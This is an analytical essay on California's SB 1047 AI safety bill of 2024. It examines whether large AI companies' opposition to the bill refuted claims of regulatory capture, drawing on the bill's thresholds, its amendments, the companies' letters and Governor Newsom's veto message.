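# Did AI companies' opposition to California's SB 1047 disprove the charge of regulatory capture?

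## The bill, the charge of regulatory capture and the reply

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have put safety duties on the developers of the most expensive AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote it. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI; Encode Justice, a youth movement; and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group that wanted the public computing cluster the bill also provided for. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a June hearing, gives the bill's aim as reducing the risk of catastrophic harm from models more advanced than any yet known to exist. The duties would have applied to "covered models",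 whose training or fine-tuning (further training to change what a model does) cost enough to cross a threshold in the bill. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol for managing catastrophic risk and be able to shut the model down. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

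Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. According to the legislature's action history, reproduced in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, the Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May and the Assembly passed it by 48 to 16 on 28 August, after amendments over the summer. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day, by 30 to 9. Some press and blog accounts give slightly different totals. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, and it never became law.

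### The charge

Regulatory capture is regulation made or run to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public. It can happen while lawmakers are drafting a rule, if a company secures requirements that it can afford to meet but its competitors cannot. It can also happen years later, when the agency has come to depend on the industry for information and staff. In either case, suspicion usually falls on incumbents, the large firms already established in a market, which in AI in 2024 included OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic.

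In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, appeared before Congress and asked it to regulate AI. Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, recalled that the request made many people suspicious, because they worried that regulation would end up advancing the interests of a few developers at the expense of competition or the public. Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety organised that statement, and its lobbying arm later sponsored SB 1047. The centre's founder, Dan Hendrycks, was also an adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. None of this shows that a company commissioned the bill, but it helps explain why the idea did not seem absurd.

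The Heritage Foundation's *California's Gift to Big Tech* (2024), a commentary from the conservative think tank dated 12 June, makes the charge of regulatory capture in its strongest form. It argues that the bill "creates insurmountable barriers to entry" and would leave a few technology giants more dominant than before, because of the cost of compliance. Reporting requirements would weigh most on developers with little money, it argues, and a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, could demand compliance from companies of any size. The commentary also alleges intent. It says that incumbents and their allies are trying to crush upstart competitors in California and elsewhere, and that "the hidden hand of Big Tech" is behind many state AI bills, working through trade associations and well-funded nonprofits.

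That last passage offers less evidence than it seems to. The "hidden hand" remark refers to more than 400 bills in over 40 states, and the commentary names no company that had lobbied for SB 1047. Six days later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the industry bodies that had taken a position on the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, all trade associations, opposed it.

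The bluntest version of the charge came from the group Freedom with AI, which thought the bill targeted open-source developers and called it "a play for regulatory capture by the big corps". The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association fighting the bill, circulated this accusation against large technology companies among the testimonials in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*.

This language conflates two claims. The motive claim is that large AI companies were behind SB 1047 or wanted it to pass. The effect claim is that the bill would have strengthened large companies against small ones, whatever the large ones wanted. Heritage made both claims. Many critics made only the effect claim, and some of them clearly did not believe the motive claim. In *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*, Brooks (2024), writing as head of public policy at Stability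 AI, a smaller developer, said that a bill aimed at Big Tech might "unintentionally" suppress open-source models. In its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024), Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, asked Newsom to consider the harm to the open-source ecosystem.

The critics had several mechanisms in mind, and some could be real even if others were not. In April the Chamber of Progress' *CA SB 1047 AI Safety Bill OPPOSE* (2024) objected that the bill gave special treatment to the largest existing models and to models built on them. It argued that new models from newcomers would face the full burden, so there would be fewer of them, and that this would "entrench the largest incumbent players".

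A different argument is based on which companies release their models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic mostly keep theirs on their own servers and sell access, while other developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), an essay from the research company Answer.AI, points out that a law aimed at the release of models will not hurt companies that rarely release one, and suggests that such a law would help them.

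Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that without open-source AI there would be no startup ecosystem to speak of. "Meta will be fine, but AI start-ups will just die," he said (The Nation, 2024). He was predicting that his employer, an incumbent that opposed the bill, would fare better than small firms. His remark is an effect claim that rules out the motive claim, at least for Meta. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* discussed the same link between Meta and those downstream, including whether the bill would discourage the company from publishing large models in future.

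Other critics worried about what would happen after the bill passed. Context Fund's *Impacts Analysis of California's SB 1047* called the planned Frontier Model Division "a highly attractive target for regulatory capture", and *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, a letter from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, made the same complaint about the division's five-person board. This prediction about how a regulator would behave could be right even if nobody was plotting capture in 2024. Much of it no longer applied after Wiener's August amendments, which the European Audiovisual Observatory records as removing the division from the bill.

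### The reply

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, was among the bill's most persistent defenders. In *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*, published in May 2024, he asked whether regulatory requirements can contribute to moats, the advantages that keep competitors out of a market. "Yes, of course," he answered, and it might happen here "to a non-trivial degree" among companies training frontier models. He expected the effect to be modest, because compliance would cost a small fraction of what the computing power cost. The bill's duties did not apply to small developers, researchers or academics. On his account, the competitor with something to fear was a company trying to break into the top group, rather than the ordinary startup critics had warned about.

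By 20 August, with the bill close to its final form, he was less accommodating. Mowshowitz (2024), in *Guide to SB 1047*, filed the idea that the bill favoured "Big Tech" over "Little Tech" under false claims. The bill applied to the first and not the second, he wrote, and Amazon, OpenAI, Google and Meta were all against it. He found it "quite the story" that requirements which fell only on big companies, and which big companies opposed, would somehow cripple small ones. He did name one route by which it could happen, the only one he thought was neither nonsense nor dishonest:

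- The bill stops a big company, probably Meta, from releasing some future open model.
- It does so because the model would materially enable critical harms, and Meta cannot take reasonable care to prevent them.
- Small companies that would have built on the model lose it.

This is the route LeCun described, with a condition attached. Mowshowitz gave two answers. First, a company whose plan depends on not taking reasonable care against catastrophe needs a new plan, and he was content for the law to force one. Second, Meta would already be unwise to release such a model, because existing law makes it liable for negligence. He did not deny in either answer that small firms would lose something in this case, but he thought the case narrow and the loss deserved. Meta would lose too, which fits poorly with the charge that the bill favored Big Tech, although companies that sell access to closed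 models would no longer face a free competitor.

Some critics had said that SB 1047 would give OpenAI and the rest of Big Tech a permanent monopoly. Later that month, after OpenAI had published a letter opposing the bill, Mowshowitz asked whether those critics would now like to take that back.

After the veto, Scott Alexander wrote on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that many opponents had called the bill a Trojan horse for regulatory capture by the big AI companies, and that it had been fun to watch three of the biggest come out against it and "prove them exactly wrong". He thought this should have changed opponents' minds, but did not think it had changed any. By his own account, though, the companies were divided. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill, xAI supported it, and Anthropic came round to it after lawmakers adopted some of its suggestions.

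Garrison Lovely, a journalist who covered the bill for The Nation, attributed the companies' hostility to liability, the legal duty to answer for harm. He was partly answering critics on the left, who suspected that the industry promoted fears of the end of the world to distract from harms AI was already doing and to control whatever regulation followed. In Obsolete's *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations*, he conceded that a licensing regime might favour established companies, because those that already have the state's permission to operate gain some shelter from those that do not. But SB 1047 relied on liability, and "no firm wants to be exposed to more liability". His distinction fits the bill, which set up no licensing regime, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted. However, Lovely considered only what a company would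 want for itself and did not compare the burden on a large firm with the burden on a small one.

Put together, the three writers' argument runs roughly as follows.

1. SB 1047's duties would have fallen on the developers of covered models, which in practice meant large companies.
2. The bill worked through liability, and no company wants more of that.
3. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill.
4. Large companies know their own interests, and they do not oppose a bill that they are behind or one that would strengthen them against their competitors.
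5. Therefore large AI companies were not behind SB 1047, and it would not have strengthened them against small ones.

Nobody stated premise 4 explicitly, and it contains two assumptions. The first is that companies do not publicly fight their own bills. This is fairly safe, and it is enough to reject the motive claim, though only for the companies that opposed the bill. Alexander's "exactly wrong" was directed at this claim, the Trojan horse. Rejecting the effect claim also requires the second assumption, that a company would recognise a competitive advantage in a burdensome law and want it enough to accept the burden. Mowshowitz's challenge about a permanent monopoly relies on that second assumption. His *Guide* also makes a separate argument, premise 1, about who would have had to comply, and that argument does not depend on whether any company opposed the bill.

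The reply leaves open the possibility that AI companies seek capture. In the same weeks, OpenAI supported another California bill, AB 3211, which would have required labels on AI-generated content, and Mowshowitz listed regulatory capture among the possible reasons. OpenAI had an unreleased watermarking tool, and no other company was known to have anything similar, so a mandate might have benefited it. He treated a company's support for a rule as grounds for suspecting capture, and its opposition as grounds for dropping that suspicion.

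The reply also doesn't show that SB 1047 was a good bill. The journalist Dylan Matthews was amused that anyone found the companies' resistance surprising, since businesses have long opposed their own regulation. But he added that their resistance didn't prove the bill was good, because some regulations are bad. Mowshowitz would have had to argue for the bill on its merits whichever side OpenAI had taken. His case was that it would make developers publish their safety plans and protect employees who reported dangers, while placing little burden on anyone else.

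## What the bill's text shows about who would have paid

Mowshowitz claimed that SB 1047 applied to Big Tech and not to Little Tech. Whether he was right depends on the bill's definitions, which changed several times before the final vote.

### Thresholds and duties

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have covered a model if a developer trained it from scratch with more than 10^26 computing operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. It would also have covered a model if a developer made it by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations and that computing cost more than $10 million. Both costs were based on the average market price of renting that much computing power in the cloud when the work began, so salaries did not count.

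From 2027, California's existing Government Operations Agency would have updated the two operation counts every year, with the approval of a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. Neither body could have lowered the dollar amounts, which would have changed only with inflation unless a new law was passed. Once 10^26 operations cost less than $100 million, any model that cost more than $100 million would already exceed the operation count, so lowering the count would not have covered any more models. Mowshowitz was very confident that prices would fall that far by January 2027. If they did, the agency could have exempted models by raising the count but could not have added any.

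Besides writing a safety and security protocol and being able to shut the model down, the developer of a covered model would have had to:

- follow the protocol, review it yearly and publish it with redactions;
- guard the model against theft and misuse;
- assess before release whether it could cause critical harm, and keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests;
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and publish a redacted report;
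- send the state's Attorney General a signed statement of compliance each year, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

The shutdown duty would have covered only copies that the developer controlled, not weights that other people had downloaded. Companies running very large computing clusters would also have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* that the bill's supporters circulated, nobody else would have had obligations except a developer's contractors, who could not have retaliated against whistleblowers.

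### Three firms

Suppose one firm trains a model for $150 million, and two others fine-tune that model, one for $2 million and one for $12 million.

| Firm | Covered? | One $500,000 audit as a share of its computing cost | Largest first penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains for $150 million | Yes, if it uses more than 10^26 operations | 0.3% | $15 million |
| Fine-tunes for $2 million | No | No audit required | None |
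| Fine-tunes for $12 million | Only if it uses at least 3 × 10^25 operations | 4.2% | $1.2 million, if a court counts only the fine-tuning |

The audit figure is uncertain because Mowshowitz took it from a prediction market that he called very lightly traded. The market gave an 81% chance that an audit would be available for less than $500,000. He estimated that the audits over a model's life would probably cost no more than 1% of what was spent on computing power to train it. Three audits at $500,000 each would be 1% of $150 million but 12.5% of $12 million.

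The $12 million firm might not have been covered at all. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, 3 × 10^25 operations cost $30 million, so $12 million buys less than half of the computing the definition required. Computing would have had to become 60% cheaper for that firm to meet the definition. Mowshowitz presumed that prices would fall that far by 2027, though he still expected few firms to reach the fine-tuning threshold.

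Developers would also have had to write a protocol, work that an auditor's fee would not cover. In a letter of 23 July to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) said that its leaders, including its chief executive, had spent months drafting the company's own version, and that the first product launch under it still revealed many ambiguities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar policies by then, as did Magic, a much smaller company. A newcomer training its first $100 million model would have had to begin work that these companies had already done. Anthropic nevertheless thought the burden reasonable for any company able to train a covered model, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had concluded in June that the bill did not create "exorbitant costs for startups seeking to train large models".

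The penalties fell more evenly on developers than the audits did, because they rose with the size of the model. A first violation could cost a developer up to 10% of the price of the computing power used in training, and a later one up to 30%, or $45 million for the $150 million model. The Attorney General could seek these penalties only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Developers could also owe damages, which had no such limit.

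On these numbers, the ordinary startup would have paid nothing directly. A small company that spent just enough to be covered would have had reason to complain, because it would have faced the same fixed costs as Google with a smaller budget.

### Andreessen Horowitz's case

Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with holdings in nearly 100 AI companies, made the fullest argument that startups would bear the bill's costs. Wiener had written to the firm on 1 July that the bill applied only to models costing over $100 million to train, or to extremely heavy fine-tuning, and so created no new liability for startups. The firm replied on 2 August, about two weeks before the last major amendments.

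The firm first claimed that even early-stage AI startups "routinely exceed" $100 million in training costs. As evidence, it said that many startups, including several of its own, had raised more than that from investors to pay for training. But the $100 million threshold applied to the computing cost of a single model, and a company that raises that much may spend it on several models, staff and serving customers. In its letter, the firm also counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations and predicted that the number would triple within a year. But 3 × 10^25 was the threshold for fine-tuning a covered model. The firm's examples, such as Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, were trained from scratch, for which the threshold was 10^26.

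Andreessen Horowitz had a stronger argument about fine-tuning. In the version of the bill it read, the fine-tuning threshold was a number of computing operations with no dollar minimum, and from 2027 the planned Frontier Model Division could have lowered that number enough to cover small firms. The firm compared this to the export controls of the 1990s, whose definition of a supercomputer would now cover a smartphone, and the comparison was fair for a rule based on operations alone.

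But it also argued that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law, because modified copies counted as "covered model derivatives". This confuses the models the bill covered with the people it held responsible. The bill's duties applied to developers, and the June version already defined a developer as someone who had done the initial training or a sufficient amount of fine-tuning. Including derivatives made the original developer responsible for what others did with its model, which is a different and more serious problem.

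The firm read the shutdown duty more accurately than Wiener did. He had assured it that the duty covered only models within a developer's control. The June definition, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set it out, applied that condition to derivatives but not to covered models themselves. The committee still told open-source developers not to worry. The final text applied the condition to covered models too.

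Complying with the bill would also have meant paying lawyers. The 2 August version would have required company officers to certify their risk assessments under penalty of perjury. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that large companies "have armies of lawyers" for such work, while startups would need expensive outside counsel, "to the benefit of big tech". The August amendments removed the perjury provision, but a covered startup would still have needed legal advice about its protocol, audits and yearly statements.

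In the same letter, the firm told Wiener that the bill had drawn open pushback from "nearly every major developer and investor in the AI ecosystem". So the firm believed both that major developers objected and that big tech would benefit. These beliefs are compatible, since the first is evidence against the motive claim and the second is the effect claim. But the firm did not explain in the letter why large companies would object to a law that handicapped their competitors.

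### What the amendments changed

An earlier version of the bill defined covered models more broadly. By Mowshowitz's account, it included any model as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024 would have been, and "everyone hated that". Because training methods improve, a small company might have reached that level a few years later for a fraction of the original cost and become subject to the bill. The $100 million minimum replaced this similar-performance test, which removed the most direct argument for the effect claim.

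One change in June had the opposite effect. The committee removed the "limited duty exemption", which had let developers avoid most duties if they could show that a model lacked dangerous capabilities. Critics had attacked the exemption although, as Mowshowitz complained in *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211*, it only narrowed the bill.

Nathan Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, described the last big round of changes for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. Four of them bear on capture:

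- Wiener abolished the Frontier Model Division, moving its main remaining tasks to the Government Operations Agency.
- He limited civil penalties against developers to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk.
- He added the permanent $10 million minimum for fine-tuning, and made clear that a firm had to reach the threshold through its own work, without counting fine-tuning by earlier hands.
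- He replaced "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law.

Eliminating the division also eliminated its power to charge developers fees for filing their certifications. Its successor could have issued binding rules for auditors and safety guidance that developers would have had to consider but could have declined to follow. The Board of Frontier Models, which would have had to approve both, would have included one member from the AI industry and one from the open-source community, and no member could have held a financial interest in a company the board regulated. Incumbents could still have lobbied over the audit rules, but they would have had much less regulatory power to capture.

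Some changes would have made compliance harder for a small covered firm. The June version required an outside auditor's certificate from 2028, while the final version required yearly audits from 2026. Courts judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care would also have considered whether its protocol was worse than those of companies with comparably powerful models. Incumbents with large safety teams would therefore have helped to set the standard for other developers.

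Many of the August changes followed requests Anthropic had made in July in its Support if Amended letter, a formal promise of support if lawmakers made stated changes. Someone who suspected capture would look for an incumbent rewriting a bill, so what Anthropic requested matters. It wanted the state to stop judging the content of protocols before any catastrophe, and to abolish the Frontier Model Division. It also wanted to exempt smaller competitors by setting a fine-tuning minimum of $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater, to limit compliance to "larger, better resourced companies". For a model that cost $150 million, the minimum would have been $15 million, and the $12 million firm in the example would have been exempt whatever happened to computing prices.

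Anthropic's request to remove the bill's rules on pricing and access is harder to interpret charitably. The June version required AI developers and cloud companies to publish uniform prices and barred them from noncompetitive conduct in setting prices or access, which might have protected small customers from large suppliers. Anthropic argued that these rules were unrelated to catastrophic risk, and lawmakers removed them. Calvin attributed the removal to complaints from startups as well as larger companies, and Mowshowitz thought the bill was better without the rules.

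Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom on 21 August that the amended bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill", but Mowshowitz estimated in *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211* that lawmakers had granted 75% or more of what Anthropic asked for, weighted by importance. Of six major requests, he counted three as granted, two as mostly granted and one as refused, which was to drop the identity checks on cloud customers. Of nine minor requests, he counted five as granted, three as partly granted and one as refused, which was to extend the deadline for reporting incidents from 72 hours to 15 days. The two assessments probably differ partly because they weighted the requests differently. Anthropic's central request was to keep the state from intervening until something had gone wrong, and it pointed out that mandatory audits and the Attorney General's power to seek court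 orders still allowed some earlier intervention.

### Open-weight models

The claim about the bill's effect is strongest for firms that fine-tune models published by others. A firm that spent $2 million on fine-tuning would have had no duties under the final text, but it would still have needed someone to publish a model worth fine-tuning.

SB 1047 required the developer of a covered model to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives would cause critical harm. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, but one that has published its weights can do neither, and anyone with modest resources can fine-tune the safeguards away. Critics therefore feared that liability for other people's modifications would make open releases too risky, according to Maginative's *California's AI Regulation Bill Heads to Assembly Vote After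 Major Amendments*. If Meta had stopped publishing its largest models for that reason, LeCun's warning about startups could have come true even if no small firm had to file any paperwork.

Supporters answered that the liability was much narrower than this suggests. A developer would have been responsible only for harm that its own creation or release of the model had caused or "materially enabled". The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* predicted that judges would ask whether the malicious actor could have done the same damage anyway. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere would not have counted. Anyone who fine-tuned the model past both thresholds would have become responsible for the result. Mowshowitz added that if the law did hamper open models more than closed ones, it would be "exactly because and to the extent that" open models were more dangerous.

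That last answer assumes that a company can predict how a court will judge the danger. Mowshowitz was right that negligence law already applied, but SB 1047 would have added to developers' exposure. It gave the Attorney General specific authority to sue and recover penalties, and it required developers to record in writing the risks they knew about. It also voided any contract term that shifted liability under the act to users in exchange for access, so Meta could not have passed the risk on through the licence for its weights. The bill was less clear about fine-tuned copies. Read literally, it counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. This looks like a drafting mistake, since supporters understood the original developer to be responsible for copies that cost less to fine-tune.

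Few models were at stake. The bill did not cover models that cost less than $100 million to train, even if their developers published the weights, and it did not require anyone to withdraw weights already in circulation. Any loss would have come later, if the best open-weight models crossed the threshold and their developers decided not to publish them. How often that happened would have depended on what courts considered reasonable care for a model that nobody can recall, and no court had ruled on that.

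## What the companies wrote and why Newsom vetoed the bill

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, and the reply to the capture charge depends on that fact. A Microsoft lobbyist called the company neutral, Amazon left little public record of its view, and Anthropic came to favour the bill slightly without endorsing it.

| Date in 2024 | Who | Form | Position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
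| 26 March | Eight trade groups, including TechNet | Joint letter | Opposed | AI safety is a federal matter, and the duties were vague or impossible |
| June | Meta | Letter to Wiener | Opposed | No agreed safety tests; unrealistic duties on open-source developers |
| 23 July | Anthropic | Letter to the Assembly | Support if Amended | The state should hold companies responsible for catastrophes, not police them beforehand |
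| By mid-August | Google | Letter to lawmakers | Opposed | California would become a bad place to develop AI |
| By mid-August | Microsoft | Letter to lawmakers; lobbyist's remark to a journalist | Neutral, according to the lobbyist | Preferred a national law |
| 21 August | OpenAI | Letter to Wiener | Opposed | The federal government should regulate frontier models |
| 21 August | Anthropic | Letter to Newsom | Mildly favourable, no endorsement | Companies should have safety plans and be honest about them |
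| 26 August | Elon Musk, head of xAI | Public post | In favour | AI is a potential risk to the public, like other regulated products |
| October to December | Amazon | Lobbying report | None stated | None stated |

### The trade groups

The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA 2024) and seven other trade groups wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 26 March, less than seven weeks after Wiener introduced the bill. The other signatories included the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, the Software and Information Industry Association, and groups representing advertisers, market researchers and manufacturers. They argued that nobody could obey the bill as it then stood, because developers had to determine that a model was safe before training it, when there was not yet a model to test. They also objected that developers would be held responsible for what other people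 did with open-source models, and they wanted the federal government to finish its own safety standards first.

Wiener amended the bill repeatedly, but the groups continued to oppose it. The software association SIIA (2024) published a coalition letter that opposed the 30 April version and repeated much of the March text. After the August amendments, the coalition acknowledged in the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) that Wiener had dealt with the perjury penalty, but still called the bill "broken at its core". On 6 September, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and 13 other groups, by then including the National Venture Capital Association, asked Newsom to veto the bill.

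This history counts against the motive claim. If large AI companies had been behind the original bill, their trade associations would have had little reason to attack it so early. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Apple and Meta all belonged to TechNet, and that some companies were letting trade associations speak for them. But membership is weak evidence of what any one company thought. Two weeks before TechNet asked Newsom to veto the bill, Anthropic told him it was probably worth having.

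In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the bill's supporters and opponents. No large AI developer was on either list, so the lists offer limited evidence about regulatory capture. The supporters included a few small technology firms, such as Elicit and Depict.ai. The opponents included associations for land title companies and for firms that supply traffic barricades.

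The trade groups also argued that the bill would hurt small firms. In their August alert, they wrote that it was "not limited to large developers", because startups would lose the chance to build on the newest models. Incumbents belonged to at least one of these groups.

### Meta, Google, Microsoft and Amazon

Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, set out the company's objections in a five-page letter to Wiener in June. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, he wrote that no benchmarks existed for the safety testing the bill required, so it was "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". He had a point, because although the June version let developers choose their own tests, the tests had to provide "reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and nobody had agreed which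 tests could do that. Wiener later changed the standard to reasonable care, which reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

Sherman also complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". Meta had more to lose from these than its closed-model competitors, but Sherman presented the harm as falling on others, writing that the bill would discourage "a key avenue for small businesses and startups to compete". Wiener replied that the bill did not cover startups or ban open sourcing. He was right about the bill's direct duties, but his reply did not answer Sherman, who was making the same argument as LeCun.

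The letter also objected to "disproportionate obligations on model developers", who could be liable for how others used their technology. In Government Technology's *Some in Industry Push Back Against California's AI Regulations*, Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San Jose State University, interpreted Meta's opposition as an attempt to avoid spending more time and money on testing. Both explanations are consistent with a company protecting its own interests, and neither suggests that it expected to gain from the bill.

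In August Meta's state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, told the Los Angeles Times editorial board that the company agreed with Wiener's goals but thought this was "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix". Wiener announced his last major amendments shortly afterwards. Meta declined to discuss them, according to the newspaper's *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). The AI Alliance, a group that Meta and IBM launched, later favoured a veto.

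News reports disagree about whether Google or Meta warned that the bill would make California one of the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* quotes those words from Google and different words from Meta's letter. Bensinger's Reuters explainer, *Big Tech wants AI to be regulated*, attributes much the same warning to Meta, but only in paraphrase. The phrase is probably Google's, because The Markup's direct quotation is better evidence. The confusion may have arisen because Meta had similarly predicted that the bill would push companies out of the state.

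A Microsoft lobbyist told Lovely that the company was officially neutral on the bill and would prefer a national law. Microsoft also sent lawmakers a long letter, and The Markup grouped it with the opponents. KQED named it among the technology companies lobbying against AI bills in Sacramento that year. But a company can dislike a bill and lobby for changes without formally opposing it, so Microsoft is best left out of the list of declared opponents.

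There is even less evidence that Amazon opposed the bill. Mowshowitz listed it among the companies against SB 1047. The California Target Book, a political reference service, reproduces a filing in which Amazon reported lobbying the governor's office and the legislature on SB 1047 and several other bills. But the filing gives no position, and it covers the last three months of 2024, after the veto. Amazon's membership of TechNet makes opposition plausible, but Amazon was also a major investor in Anthropic. Defenders of the reply don't need Amazon as an example, and their case would be stronger without it.

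OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator had registered lobbyists working on the bill, according to Ghaffary (2024). KQED reported that OpenAI had hired its first lobbyist in Sacramento that spring. These records show that the companies took the bill seriously, but not how much they spent on it or what they said in private.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI took no public position until mid-August, when a spokeswoman criticised the bill in the New York Times. On 21 August, six days after Wiener announced the amendments, OpenAI (2024) wrote to him that regulation of frontier models should be "shaped and implemented at the federal level". Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security, which federal agencies understood better, and that states would compete with those agencies for a small pool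 of experts. He also said that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and that engineers and companies might leave California.

Wiener answered that Kwon's letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. This is almost right, since Kwon objected to the safety and security protocols, the Attorney General's powers and the Board of Frontier Models only because a state would be in charge of them. He didn't ask for any duty to be changed.

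Mowshowitz therefore asked whether OpenAI would support an identical law passed by Congress, with the state's work given to federal agencies such as the Justice Department and the US AI Safety Institute, the government's centre for testing advanced models. Kwon's letter does not settle the question. He named three federal bills that OpenAI had endorsed, which would have given the institute congressional backing, widened access to research computing and paid for AI education. As he described them, none would have placed a safety duty on OpenAI. He did accept that states could regulate some matters, such as deepfakes and bias in hiring, and OpenAI was then supporting California's AB 3211.

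The letter also complicates Lovely's explanation that companies opposed SB 1047 because they feared liability. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice agreed with Lovely, telling The Markup that "liability is alien to tech". Meta and the trade groups complained about liability at length, but Kwon never mentioned it. OpenAI may have been worried about lawsuits and preferred to talk about national security, but that is an inference about its motives.

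Anthropic wrote to Newsom the same day OpenAI wrote to Wiener, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Anthropic (2024) thought the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added, "we are not certain of this". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, saw value in requiring every covered developer to adopt a safety plan and tell the truth about it, since some companies had no plan and nothing stopped the others from misleading the public about theirs. He agreed with OpenAI that federal regulation might be best in theory, but doubted Congress would act in time, because serious misuse could come in as little as one to three years.

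Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said when he published the letter that it "isn't an endorsement". Amodei still had concerns, including that the whistleblower protections were open to abuse. Observers disagreed about the company's position. Alexander counted Anthropic among the bill's supporters, while Consumer Watchdog, a California advocacy group, put it among the companies that "still don't like the bill". In the letter, Anthropic told the governor that signing SB 1047 was probably better than not signing it, but did not sponsor, formally support or campaign for the bill. It is therefore wrong to say that Anthropic opposed the final version, though saying it "backed the bill" overstates its position.

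Amodei also addressed the effect claim. He wrote that the bill would apply to Anthropic and other large developers "while largely exempting smaller players", which is consistent with the bill's thresholds. He also wrote that the burden looked feasible for "companies like ours", but this doesn't settle whether it would be feasible for a smaller company just above the thresholds. Anthropic had also helped to amend the bill it was judging.

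Musk was the other head of a large developer to support the bill. On 26 August he wrote that it was "a tough call" but that California "should probably pass" the bill. He said he had argued for AI regulation for more than 20 years. This was a personal post, not a formal letter from xAI, but people have generally treated it as the company's position. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, suggested that Musk was leaving California and then supporting a law that would hurt it. Mowshowitz pointed out that xAI was still in California. The bill also covered any developer doing business in the state, wherever it was based.

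Musk's support also matters because xAI was a newcomer trying to catch up with OpenAI and Google, and critics had said that the bill would keep newcomers out. But xAI was unusually rich, so his support is little evidence of how the bill would have affected a company that could barely afford to train one covered model.

### The veto

Newsom (2024) wrote that he vetoed the bill because it regulated models by their size instead of the risks posed by their use. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill treated all large systems alike, whether people used them for critical decisions, sensitive data or basic tasks.

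Newsom rejected two arguments that opponents had made to him. NetChoice (2024), a technology trade group, had written in a joint letter that the harms the bill addressed were "entirely theoretical". Newsom disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, and said that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He also disagreed with those who thought the state had no role in regulating AI's national security implications, which was OpenAI's main argument. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act.

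Newsom's veto message does not mention regulatory capture, startups, competition between AI companies or open-source models. Newsom worried about curtailing innovation, but he did not say that the bill would favour large firms. A law that addressed his main objection might even have regulated some of the small developers that SB 1047 left out.

Alexander thought this reasoning was insincere. Opponents had demanded guarantees that the bill would apply only to big companies, he wrote, and supporters had gladly given them. He doubted that anyone wanted the bill stopped because it regulated too few small models. One of his sources suggested, more charitably, that Newsom wanted to regulate the uses of AI instead of the models themselves. Alexander replied that this would not help if a terrorist group modified a published model to make a weapon, because the group would be unlikely to obey California's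 rules.

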